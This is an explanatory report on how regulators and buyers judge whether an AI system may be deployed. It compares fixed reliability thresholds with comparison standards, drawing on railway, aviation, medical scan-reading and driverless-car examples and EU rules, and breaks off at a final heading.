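# Individual and group-level standards for deciding whether an AI system may be deployed

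## The two choices in a deployment decision

A deployment decision is a decision by a developer, buyer or regulator to release, restrict or withdraw an AI system. Examples include a hospital buying software that reads X-rays, an AI company releasing a new model, and the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Whoever decides must make two choices, which people often treat as one. The first is the standard, which can require the system either to reach a fixed level of reliability or to do at least as well as whatever would otherwise do the job. The second is the evidence, which can be the system's own record or figures for some group to which it belongs.

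The same AI system can be allowed under one standard and barred under another. Suppose a company offers a hospital a system that checks chest scans for tumours and gets 3% of scans wrong. If the hospital accepts only diagnostic tools that err on at most 1% of scans, it cannot use the system. If it accepts any tool that does at least as well as the doctors who read the scans now, and those doctors err on 5%, it can. Now suppose the health ministry finds that the average AI scan reader on the market gets 8% wrong, and bars hospitals from using any of them until the average falls below 5%. The hospital then cannot use this system, even though the system's own error rate is already well below 5%.

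The two choices combine to give four kinds of rule, all of which exist in practice. European railway law sets a fixed threshold for individual systems. If a technical system's failure could lead directly to a catastrophe, its makers need not reduce the risk further once it fails at most once per billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). This threshold does not depend on how often other companies' equipment fails. *Is it safe enough?* (Van Veen, 2014) explains the rule to railway managers.

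French law on driverless transport uses a comparison instead. A new shuttle line's overall safety must at least match the existing level, or that of systems that provide a comparable service. Its backers have to demonstrate this case by case because vehicles, route and operating rules combine differently every time, according to the *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) from STRMTG, the French state agency that oversees such systems.

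Group evidence can also support a comparison. Van Veen's example is the station platform, which railways have built in more or less the same way for over 170 years. A new platform of the usual design passes based on the record of platforms in general, before it has any accident figures of its own.

The nearest case to a fixed threshold with group evidence is the EU's AI Act, though it is the loosest fit of the four. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, mentions that the Act places some safety duties on developers of the largest AI systems. The threshold is based on size, not reliability, and belonging to the class of large systems is used in place of a measurement of risk.

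| | Individual evidence | Group evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed threshold** | The scan reader must itself err on no more than 1% of scans. Real case: the EU railway limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. | The ministry bars all scan readers until their average error falls below 5%. Real case: the AI Act's duties for the largest systems. |
| **Comparison standard** | The scan reader must do at least as well as the doctors when both read the same scans. Real case: the French rule for driverless transport. | The scan reader passes because products of its type usually do better than doctors. Real case: the station platform. |

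### Failure rates and what they leave out

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Thirty misread scans out of 1,000 is a rate of 3%. The result can change depending on what the failures are divided by. In *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a study for the EU's maritime safety agency, Spouge and Skjong (2015) warn that deaths per kilometre can mislead when comparing fast and slow means of transport, and that deaths per hour can confuse when adding up activities of different lengths.

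Total harm depends on how much people use a system as well as on its failure rate. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a single device running continuously would fail about once in 114,000 years, but a fleet of 10,000 would produce a failure about every eleven years. Spouge and Skjong describe two European industries that dealt with growth in opposite ways. Rail policy holds the risk to each passenger steady, or lowers it where cost-effective, and lets total deaths rise with traffic. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, decided that the total number of accidents from air traffic management must not rise, so if flights double, the risk per flight has to halve.

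Any measured rate is also uncertain. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the measured figure, given the amount of data. If the scan reader made 3 errors on a test of 100 scans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. (Over many repeated tests, about 95% or more of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.) Both the hospital's 1% limit and the doctors' 5% lie inside that range, so the test can't show whether the system meets the limit or beats the doctors. With 30 errors on 1,000 scans, the interval shrinks to roughly 2.0% to 4.3%. The system then clearly fails the limit and clearly beats the doctors, provided the doctors' 5% was measured equally well.

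The doctors here are the comparator, meaning the person, process or system the candidate is compared with. But "the doctors" could mean the average specialist, the best one, or whoever is on duty at four in the morning. Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. UN and EU rules take human driving as the baseline, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that the UN rule does not tie that baseline to the conditions in which the car will operate.

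Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a stated baseline, while absolute risk is the total. The scan reader's absolute risk is 30 errors per 1,000 scans. Its marginal risk is minus 20 compared with doctors who make 50 errors, and plus 10 compared with a rival product that makes 20. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list possible baselines for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which makes their absolute probability very hard to estimate. That is a good practical reason to use marginal risk, but the total risk can still be large when a system adds little to it.

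### Keeping the standard apart from the evidence

The standard is what must be true of the system, and the evidence is the data people use to find out whether it is true. A fixed threshold can be checked using individual tests or averages, and so can a comparison. People tend to use individual tests for thresholds and averages for comparisons only out of habit.

A railway example shows how both standards can apply to one system. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) deals with a train that must detect obstacles and then sound its horn or brake without a driver. No code of practice covers this function yet, so the developers can seek approval either by comparing the train with a reference system or by calculating whether the probability of an accident with one death is below 10⁻⁷ and that of an accident with more deaths is below 10⁻⁹. Both routes need the same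 core data on how well the train predicts and detects collisions in all relevant conditions. The calculation also needs timetables, braking properties, the geometry of the route, the likelihood of obstacles, and the number of passengers. A comparison can probably do without much of that, since the reference system would face the same track and obstacles.

The choices can also be mixed the other way, with a fixed threshold applied to group evidence. For example, a hospital with a 1% limit might accept a scan reader that nobody has tested locally, because twenty products built on the same software average 0.7%. The scan reader could still exceed the limit, because nineteen products at just under 0.6% and one at 3% also average 0.7%.

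The distinction between the standard and the evidence matters most when people disagree, because more testing can only help resolve disputes about the evidence. If a doctor objects that the company tested only 100 scans, all from one clinic, a bigger test might well change that doctor's mind. But no amount of further testing will resolve an objection to the standard itself, such as a doctor's view that 3% is too high regardless of how well human readers do.

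### GAMAB, MEM and ALARP

Engineers debated how safe a technology must be long before AI, and three of their rules often come up in discussions of AI. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists all three among the criteria available to developers of automated driving.

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". It is a comparison standard that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing ones. French regulations now use *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*, so the same standard is also called GAME. Because the comparison is global, the French guide lets the designer of a driverless shuttle offset a weakness in one part with a gain in another part or with an operating rule. But the designer cannot count the lives saved because passengers leave their cars at home.

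The weakness, as Spouge and Skjong note, is that the result depends on which systems are chosen for comparison. A sufficiently unsafe comparator would justify almost any new system. STRMTG therefore requires the reference system to have run for at least two years with a good record and to resemble the new one in type and conditions of use. A system whose record has revealed a safety shortfall cannot serve as the reference, because matching an unsatisfactory system does not justify opening another. Designers must also take account of advances in good engineering practice since the reference was built. If nothing comparable to a novel system exists, French law accepts a dedicated safety study. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) includes a version of that study with numerical safety targets, so a fixed threshold can replace the comparison when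 there is no suitable reference.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is a fixed threshold that lets a new technology add only a small fraction to the lowest death rate of any age group, that of older children. The version in the European railway standard EN 50126 sets this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and allows one new system to add at most a twentieth of that, 10⁻⁵, because a person is exposed to many technical systems at once. An advantage of MEM is that the cap does not depend on how dangerous existing machines are. However, the choice of a twentieth is a judgement, and MEM does not account for the technology's benefits.

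ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British law. The Court of Appeal defined it in a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a measure out only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because a measure can be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Most cases don't involve such a calculation, since inspectors usually check whether a firm follows recognised good practice.

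ALARP in effect compares a system with a safer version of itself, so it doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table. Suppose the scan reader's maker could cut errors from 3% to 2% by having a second model check every image, at £2 a scan. Over 1,000 scans, the check would cost £2,000 and prevent ten errors, some of them missed tumours. Under ALARP, the maker would almost certainly have to add it, even though the system already outperforms the doctors.

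The weighing also applies only below a fixed threshold. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, sorts risks into three regions. In the intolerable region the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, and in the "broadly acceptable" region following up-to-date codes and good practice can be enough. Case-by-case weighing applies in the region between them. For members of the public, Spouge and Skjong put the upper British boundary at a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 and the lower at one in a million.

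*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that ALARP can be both too strict and too lax for new technology. It can force developers to keep reducing a risk that is already reasonable. But if there is no practicable way to reduce a serious risk, a developer could claim to have done everything practicable and go ahead. The upper limit solves the second problem, but only where somebody has set one.

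The idea of a practicable limit entered European AI law through a dispute about the wording of the AI Act. The European Commission's draft required developers to reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible", without mentioning cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable because developers have to stop somewhere, and will be tempted to fudge their reasons if the rule gives them no legitimate place to stop. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits.

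### Who decides

Behrens and Özcan found that in four older industries (nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation), a government agency commonly defines the acceptable risk and the company has to prove that its product meets it. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, requires operators to keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. In AI they found mainly self-governance, in which the developer sets the standard, runs the tests and acts on the results. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models.

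The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and restrict their access to the market ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...").

Buyers have the least evidence. A hospital can set whatever standard it likes for an AI system that reads scans, but it will seldom have thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses to test every product it is offered. It will often have to rely on the vendor's figures or on how products of the same kind have performed elsewhere.

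## Choosing between a fixed threshold and a comparison

If a hospital turns down an AI scan reader, its doctors keep reading the scans and making mistakes while it waits for a better product. The harm from those mistakes is the main argument for a comparison standard.

Suppose a health service makes a million diagnostic decisions a year and its doctors get 5% of them wrong, which is 50,000 errors. An AI system on sale today would get 3% wrong, or 30,000. A regulator that only requires the system to do better than the doctors would allow it now. A regulator that requires an error rate of 1% would wait a year, until the maker releases a version that achieves it. After that, the health service would use the 1% system under either policy, so the fixed threshold leads to 20,000 extra errors, all in the first year. In general, the number of extra errors is the number of decisions a year, multiplied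 by the gap between the error rates of the doctors and the first AI system, and by the length of the wait in years.

This assumes that hospitals can switch to the 1% version as soon as it appears. If buying the 3% system ties them to it for ten years, early release leads to 300,000 errors over the decade. Waiting leads to 50,000 in the first year and 10,000 in each of the other nine, or 140,000 in all, so the regulator was right to wait.

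The calculation also assumes a one-year wait. If the maker can only get from 3% to 1% by learning from real patients, a regulator who insists on 1% may never get it. Early release could also delay the better version if approval at 3% removes the maker's reason to improve.

### The Enemy of Good

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting didn't reduce deaths under any of the conditions they tried, and its effect ranged from almost no difference to more than half a million additional deaths.

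Kalra and Groves (2017) describe their model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user enters assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how fast driverless cars will spread and improve, whether owners can upgrade them, and how much they will increase the demand for travel. The model then calculates annual road deaths with and without driverless cars under those assumptions, so its results are not forecasts.

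RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the researchers' 500 sets of assumptions for the United States. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 and reach the same share of miles in 30 years. They save 580,000 lives, because the faster uptake doesn't make up for the 20-year delay.

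The case for early deployment depends heavily on the assumption that the cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, but they thought this implausible. It looks less implausible now. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) quotes a figure from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have on the same roads. Its cars had driven about 220 million miles by then, less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo did need public roads to reach this record, but it needed very little driving on them. A small, supervised release of this kind lies between the two policies that RAND compared.

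The model does not include public reaction. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths, and thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" the two policies. The model also treats the cars' safety as known, but a regulator has to measure it. Kalra conceded that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car was safer than a human driver. A regulator who aims to admit only cars that are 10% safer than human drivers could easily admit one that is 10% less safe.

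Nor did RAND compare early release with other ways of spending the effort. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if the cars do turn out to be safer. A country can of course do both, so this is mainly an argument about priorities. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company that develops driverless vehicles, and stated that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the report.)

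### Bad comparators and growing use

Advocates of a stricter standard often start from the fact that human driving kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States. Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) likens using that record as the benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it performs as well as no seat belt. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a belt that works as well as no belt saves nobody, while a car that crashes 40% less often than people do saves lives from the first day, and rejecting that car leaves human drivers on the road.

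The objection has more force when somebody could replace or improve the comparator. If a clinic's untrained staff miss a third of tumours on scans, an AI system that misses 30% passes the comparison, even though the clinic should hire a radiologist. French transport law deals with such cases by not allowing an unsatisfactory system to be used as the reference.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a subtler version, which they call a risk subsidy. Suppose cars with a computer driver have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Suppose also that these cars are more dangerous when the computer drives than when a person does. The automation then causes additional deaths, even though the cars are safer than average. Koopman and Widen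 cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. The fair comparison here is to the same car driven by a person, with emergency braking. More generally, it is to the best alternative that people could realistically put in place.

A comparison of rates also doesn't account for growth in use. Suppose the AI scan reader is so cheap that the number of scans triples to three million a year. At a 3% error rate, it makes 90,000 errors, compared with 50,000 when doctors read all the scans. The number of errors rises by 80% even though the error rate falls by 40%. With these rates, total errors rise whenever use grows by more than two-thirds.

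But the two million added scans also bring 1.94 million correct readings that nobody would have had before. If a correct reading does an amount of good *b* and a wrong one does an amount of harm *c*, the added scans do good overall when 0.97*b* is greater than 0.03*c*, or when an error does less than about 32 times as much harm as a correct reading does good. This is easy to believe for people who have symptoms and no access to a doctor. It may be false for repeat scans of healthy people, where a correct all-clear is worth little and a false alarm can lead to surgery.

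Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, raises the same problem about robotaxis. Cheap rides will probably lead people to travel more miles, and some passengers will switch from buses and trains, which are safer per passenger-mile. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he therefore prefers to measure deaths per head of population rather than per mile. A reader's comment below the essay agrees about the bus passengers but not about people who make trips they couldn't make before. The commenter argues that those trips have value, and that society already chooses not to enforce a 40 mph limit on interstate highways even though it would save lives.

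Individual and group-level standards should be considered separately. Someone who leaves a bus for a robotaxi takes on more risk for some convenience, while a blind person who can now get to work alone gains a great deal. A cap on total accidents, like the one Eurocontrol adopted for air traffic, would treat both trips alike.

### Shared failures, uneven harm and catastrophes

Human errors are mostly independent of each other, while copies of one AI system share their faults. If doctors err independently on 5% of a million scans a year, the yearly total will fall between 49,500 and 50,500 in about 98 years out of 100. An AI system that reads as many scans, and errs on 2.1% of them for 51 weeks and on half of them in the week after a faulty update, averages about 3% over the year. But it misreads almost 10,000 scans in that one week, across all the hospitals that use it. Koopman and Widen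 point out that a good early record can't rule out such a cluster of errors, because forecasts from such records usually assume that failures are independent.

San Francisco had a mild case in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than the staff could clear them. Engineers had built the cars to stop when in doubt, so cars stood still with their hazard lights on, several of them at the same junctions. Slotkin points out that none of them crashed, nobody got hurt, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night.

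A stricter limit on the average error rate wouldn't solve this problem, since a 1% average can still include a terrible week. It helps more to send each update to a few hospitals first, keep the old version ready, and have people who can take over. Shared software is also easier to correct than a thousand doctors who each have to unlearn the same mistake, because one correction fixes every copy.

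An AI system can improve results on average and still make them worse for some people. Suppose the AI reader errs on 2% of scans from nine-tenths of patients and on 12% of scans from the remaining tenth, perhaps because few people like them appeared in its training data. Its average error rate is 3%, but one patient in ten is more than twice as likely to get a wrong result from the AI as from the doctors. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which Koopman and Widen discuss, says that driverless cars should not increase the risk to any category of road user, even if total harm falls.

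The hospital can easily resolve the conflict by having doctors keep reading the scans of that tenth of patients. The overall error rate then drops to 2.3%, which is lower than if the AI system read everyone's scans. The conflict is harder to avoid on the road, because a car can't hand over to a human driver each time it meets a pedestrian.

A rule that no group may ever be made worse off is also difficult to apply. Suppose a system is exactly as good as the doctors for each of 20 groups, and the hospital tests each group separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm. There is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to do worse. Rejecting the system also harms the patients whose scans the doctors misread and the system would have read correctly, although nobody can name them in advance.

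Rare catastrophes are the hardest case for a comparison. An AI system that runs part of a power grid might prevent 200 deaths a year from ordinary faults but have a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a collapse that kills a million people. The expected toll from collapse is 100 deaths a year, so the system passes a simple comparison of expected deaths, with a net 100 fewer a year.

The one in 10,000 is largely a guess, unlike the 200, which comes from counting. If the true annual chance is one in 2,000, the expected toll is 500 a year and the system does far more harm than good. Experience won't reveal the true chance soon enough to help, because a decade without a collapse has a probability of 99.9% if the chance is one in 10,000 and 99.5% if it is one in 2,000.

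This is a good reason for a separate limit on catastrophic risk, which routine improvements cannot offset. The European railway limit for failures that lead directly to a catastrophe works this way. But the same lack of data makes it hard to show that the system meets the limit. The old grid could also collapse, and if the AI system would make that less likely, a limit that ignores the old grid's risk could keep the more dangerous grid in service.

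### Koopman's conditions

Driverless car engineers call the comparison with human drivers "positive risk balance". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it as a lower risk of injury and death than in a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made licensing conditional on driverless cars causing less harm than human drivers.

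Koopman thinks a positive risk balance is necessary but not enough. He imagines that all cars in the United States become driverless overnight and yearly road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this outcome despite the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks it would have good reason to.

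Koopman therefore adds further conditions. A driverless car should:

- avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, including crashes that are somebody else's fault
- bring no substantial increase in risk for an identifiable group of road users
- have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obey the rules of the road unless circumstances justify an exception
- do nothing that could cost a human driver their licence
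- conform to the industry's safety and security standards
- not make transport as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from trains

The car has to meet every condition, and doing very well on one doesn't make up for failing another. Koopman takes this approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. The decision-maker sets a limit for each concern and accepts an option that stays within all of them, without searching for the best one.

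Each condition covers cases that others miss. A fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have no specific defect for a regulator to recall, yet it would make the roads more dangerous if it replaced older drivers. A car that blocks a fire engine may not appear in the injury statistics. European law gives little guidance on such cases. It names net accident statistics as an example of an acceptance criterion, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* finds it unclear how regulators could deal with anything beyond them.

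Several of Koopman's conditions are comparisons, either with a professional driver or with the present risk to pedestrians. Another, conformity with industry standards, is closer to a fixed threshold. So the list mostly replaces one comparison with several, and the decision-maker cannot average them.

Those who worry about delay reply that every added condition can keep a life-saving system off the road. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers on an average day. As far as anyone knows, Slotkin adds, the day of the San Francisco outage was no exception, but only the stationary robotaxis made the news. In Koopman's own example, keeping the human drivers for another year would mean losing 30,000 lives. Koopman accepts in a footnote that saving lives overall is good, and that his approach would at first save "potentially not-quite-as-many".

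Koopman's argument rests on a prediction about public acceptance and a claim about fairness. If the public would shut down the industry after a few shocking crashes, the extra conditions could save lives in the long run, much as Kalra suggested. The fairness claim is that the children in the example bear a risk that human drivers don't impose on them, so that other people can be safer. That claim has to hold even if the public would tolerate the crashes.

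But the example is also persuasive because the fault looks easy to fix. A company that knows its cars run red lights near schools can change the software or keep the cars away from schools, and still save most of the 30,000 lives. If nobody knows how to remove the defect, enforcing the conditions could mean losing many more of those lives. A regulator then has to decide how much extra risk to one group is acceptable for the sake of everyone else, and Koopman's list includes no figure for that.

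In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose shortening the wait by letting a company release its cars with less certainty about their safety than traditional engineering requires. In return, the company would have to show sound engineering and a strong safety culture, and accept stricter monitoring of the cars once they are in use.

### How much safety the public demands

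Surveys suggest that most people want driverless cars to be far safer than the average driver. In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a car with an Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer, the level at which RAND's more permissive policy would release it.

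The same people thought highly of their own driving. Their median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated their driving more highly also demanded a safer car.

The second study, with 896 people, used rankings instead. The median respondent claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of the population. People were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety.

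In the third study, 1,925 online participants demanded on average that a self-driving car be safer than 79% of drivers, and that a human driver be safer than 68%. Half of them had first read that most people overrate their own abilities. This lowered their ranking of themselves from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation, and part of the gap seems to come from a dislike of being driven by a machine.

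Other surveys had similar results. Koopman and Widen cite one from 2018 in which people considered a self-driving car tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broadly acceptable only if it was a hundred times as safe. Koopman also cites an American Automobile Association survey from early 2025, which still found that most respondents were afraid of self-driving cars.

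These figures are a poor basis for a legal limit. Respondents were imagining a future, and Shariff and colleagues warn that people may behave quite differently when they can buy a ride. The scales also measure different things, since being safer than 79% of drivers doesn't mean having 79% fewer crashes. Above all, respondents were asked whether they would ride, which is a different decision from whether others should be allowed to.

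A person can reasonably demand that a self-driving car be much safer than the average driver before switching to it. If a driver with half the average accident rate switches to a car that is 10% safer than average, their risk rises from 50% of the average to 90%, an increase of 80%. That driver should keep driving, but this is no reason to forbid the car to someone who drives badly. Pedestrians, however, face the car's risk whether or not they want the technology.

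Some public preferences would lead to more deaths if a regulator followed them. Shariff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working plus a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants chose the first, apparently because harm from something meant to protect them felt like a betrayal. The second is the better choice unless the harm it causes is about a hundred times worse than the vaccine failing.

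There is still a case for giving the public a say. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) want developers to justify their trade-offs to the people affected, or to representatives such as regulators, who should be able to accept them. This suits choices about values, such as how much extra risk to pedestrians is acceptable in exchange for safer passengers. But it doesn't require a regulator to adopt a number based partly on people's mistaken views of their own driving. A sensible regulator would use the surveys to judge what people care about and how likely a backlash is, and set the limit on other grounds.

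### Combining a floor with a comparison

A regulator can use both standards, since they guard against different harms. A system must then meet a fixed threshold and do at least as well as the comparator. For example, a hospital might approve an AI scan reader if its average error rate is no higher than the doctors' 5% and its error rate for every large group of patients is below 8%. The system that errs on 12% of scans from a tenth of patients passes the comparison with doctors but exceeds the 8% limit for that group. The hospital could still use it for the other nine-tenths of patients.

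A floor can do harm when the comparator can't meet it either. If the hospital sets the floor at a 2% error rate while its doctors err on 5% of cases, it rejects a system that errs on 3% and keeps the less accurate doctors, with all the harm that delay causes. A floor does the least damage when it covers harms that the present system rarely causes, or when the regulator is prepared to enforce it against the present system too.

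Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposed a similar rule in *Safety First, Always* (June 2026). Under its Gain and Guard Rule, driverless cars would have to cut deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold on average before full commercial release, and they could not do worse than human drivers in any single operating environment, such as a type of road or weather. Both parts compare the cars with human drivers, but the second works as a floor because good results elsewhere can't offset a failure in one environment.

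Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by a contributor to the proposal, considers RAND's objection that delaying cars until they are ten times as safe as human drivers would lead to more deaths. The proposal addresses this by releasing the cars in stages, with pilot projects when they are, for example, two and four times as safe. This should prevent some of those deaths, but only in the places that host a pilot.

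The review also argues that the tenfold bar is realistic because Waymo has already reached it. That is true for serious-injury crashes, where a 94% reduction is almost seventeenfold. But the review gives a reduction of 82%, or less than sixfold, for all crashes with injuries. If the rule requires a tenfold reduction on each measure, Waymo, the leading company, doesn't yet meet it.

The requirement for each environment is even harder to check. There is roughly one death per hundred million miles driven on American roads, so there will almost never be enough data on deaths for a single district or type of weather. Changing Lanes suggests counting injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal driving instead, and agreeing in advance on the list of environments and the minimum amount of data for each. This makes the rule workable, but it assumes that a car with few minor crashes will also have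 few fatal ones.

How much weight each part of a combined rule should carry depends on the case.

| | Favours a comparison | Favours a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **If the system is rejected** | A more harmful alternative carries on | The task can wait, or a safer alternative is available |
| **The comparator** | Acceptable, and its failure rate is known | Dangerous but replaceable, or missing |
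| **Amount of use** | About the same as before | Likely to grow, with little benefit from the added use |
| **Type of failure** | Separate, limited and reversible | Simultaneous, catastrophic or irreversible |
| **Who bears the risk** | The people who benefit | Others, who have no choice |
| **How the system improves** | Through real use, with easy upgrades | In testing, or buyers can't easily replace it |

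## Setting a fixed threshold and testing a system against it

A regulator that wants a fixed threshold has to set one and then test whether a system meets it. One way to set the threshold is to divide the total harm people will tolerate by the amount of use they expect. If a health service expects AI to read 500,000 scans a year and will tolerate 5,000 wrong readings, the limit is an error rate of 1%.

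Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from a division of this kind. Accident records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed system failures to cause one catastrophe per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

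Other industries can then use the number as a precedent. The European railway limit is also 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. Using a precedent avoids a long argument about where to set the limit, but the same number can mean something different in another industry. In aviation, 10⁻⁹ applies to each type of catastrophic failure. A regulator who applied it to all the catastrophic failures of an AI system together would be setting a limit a hundred times stricter than aviation sets for all of an airliner's systems combined.

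Where there is no useful accident record, experts have to judge what is tolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear plants, where the yearly risk limits for members of the public are one in 10,000 and one in a million, the same figures that bound the middle region of ALARP. The numbers are round because they come from a judgement about what people should have to put up with, which no accident record could supply.

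### The EU's figure for driverless vehicles

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. They must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology, where available. A footnote gives an indicative figure they could use, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

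The footnote doesn't include the calculation, but we can check the figure roughly. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, that would mean 200 billion hours of driving, or almost two hours a day for each of the EU's roughly 300 million cars, vans, trucks and buses. Most vehicles are driven less than that, so the figure is probably somewhat stricter than the current average.

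Dividing deaths per hour by the average speed gives deaths per mile. At 25 mph, 10⁻⁷ per hour is 4 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, or 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car that just met the EU figure at that speed would be about 2.7 times as safe as they were. The margin over European drivers would be smaller, because European roads are safer.

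The hourly limit also becomes stricter per mile as speed increases. It allows a shuttle that averages 10 mph to cause one death per 100 million miles, about the American rate, but allows a car that averages 50 mph to cause only 0.2 deaths over the same distance. This makes some sense, since fast roads such as motorways tend to have fewer deaths per mile than city streets. But a manufacturer could also meet an hourly limit more easily by letting its cars sit in traffic.

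The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) points out in its guidance that the figure does not reflect how well competent and careful drivers perform, although manufacturers should consider this under the regulation. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a figure based on careful drivers would be lower. The JRC also suggests that manufacturers could tighten their criteria over time.

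The figure is therefore a comparison with existing traffic, expressed as a constant. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The regulation also requires a comparison with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*). A car that met the 10⁻⁷ figure overall but was worse than human drivers at pedestrian crossings should fail.

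The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves and left the 10⁻⁷ figure unchanged. It also describes the existing cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle under the EU's small-series scheme, which the Commission wants to lift for self-parking cars first. At exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would cause about one death every two years, and a million would cause about 365 a year. A limit that seems strict for a small fleet may therefore need to be reviewed before the cap is lifted.

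### A medical approval in full: IDx-DR

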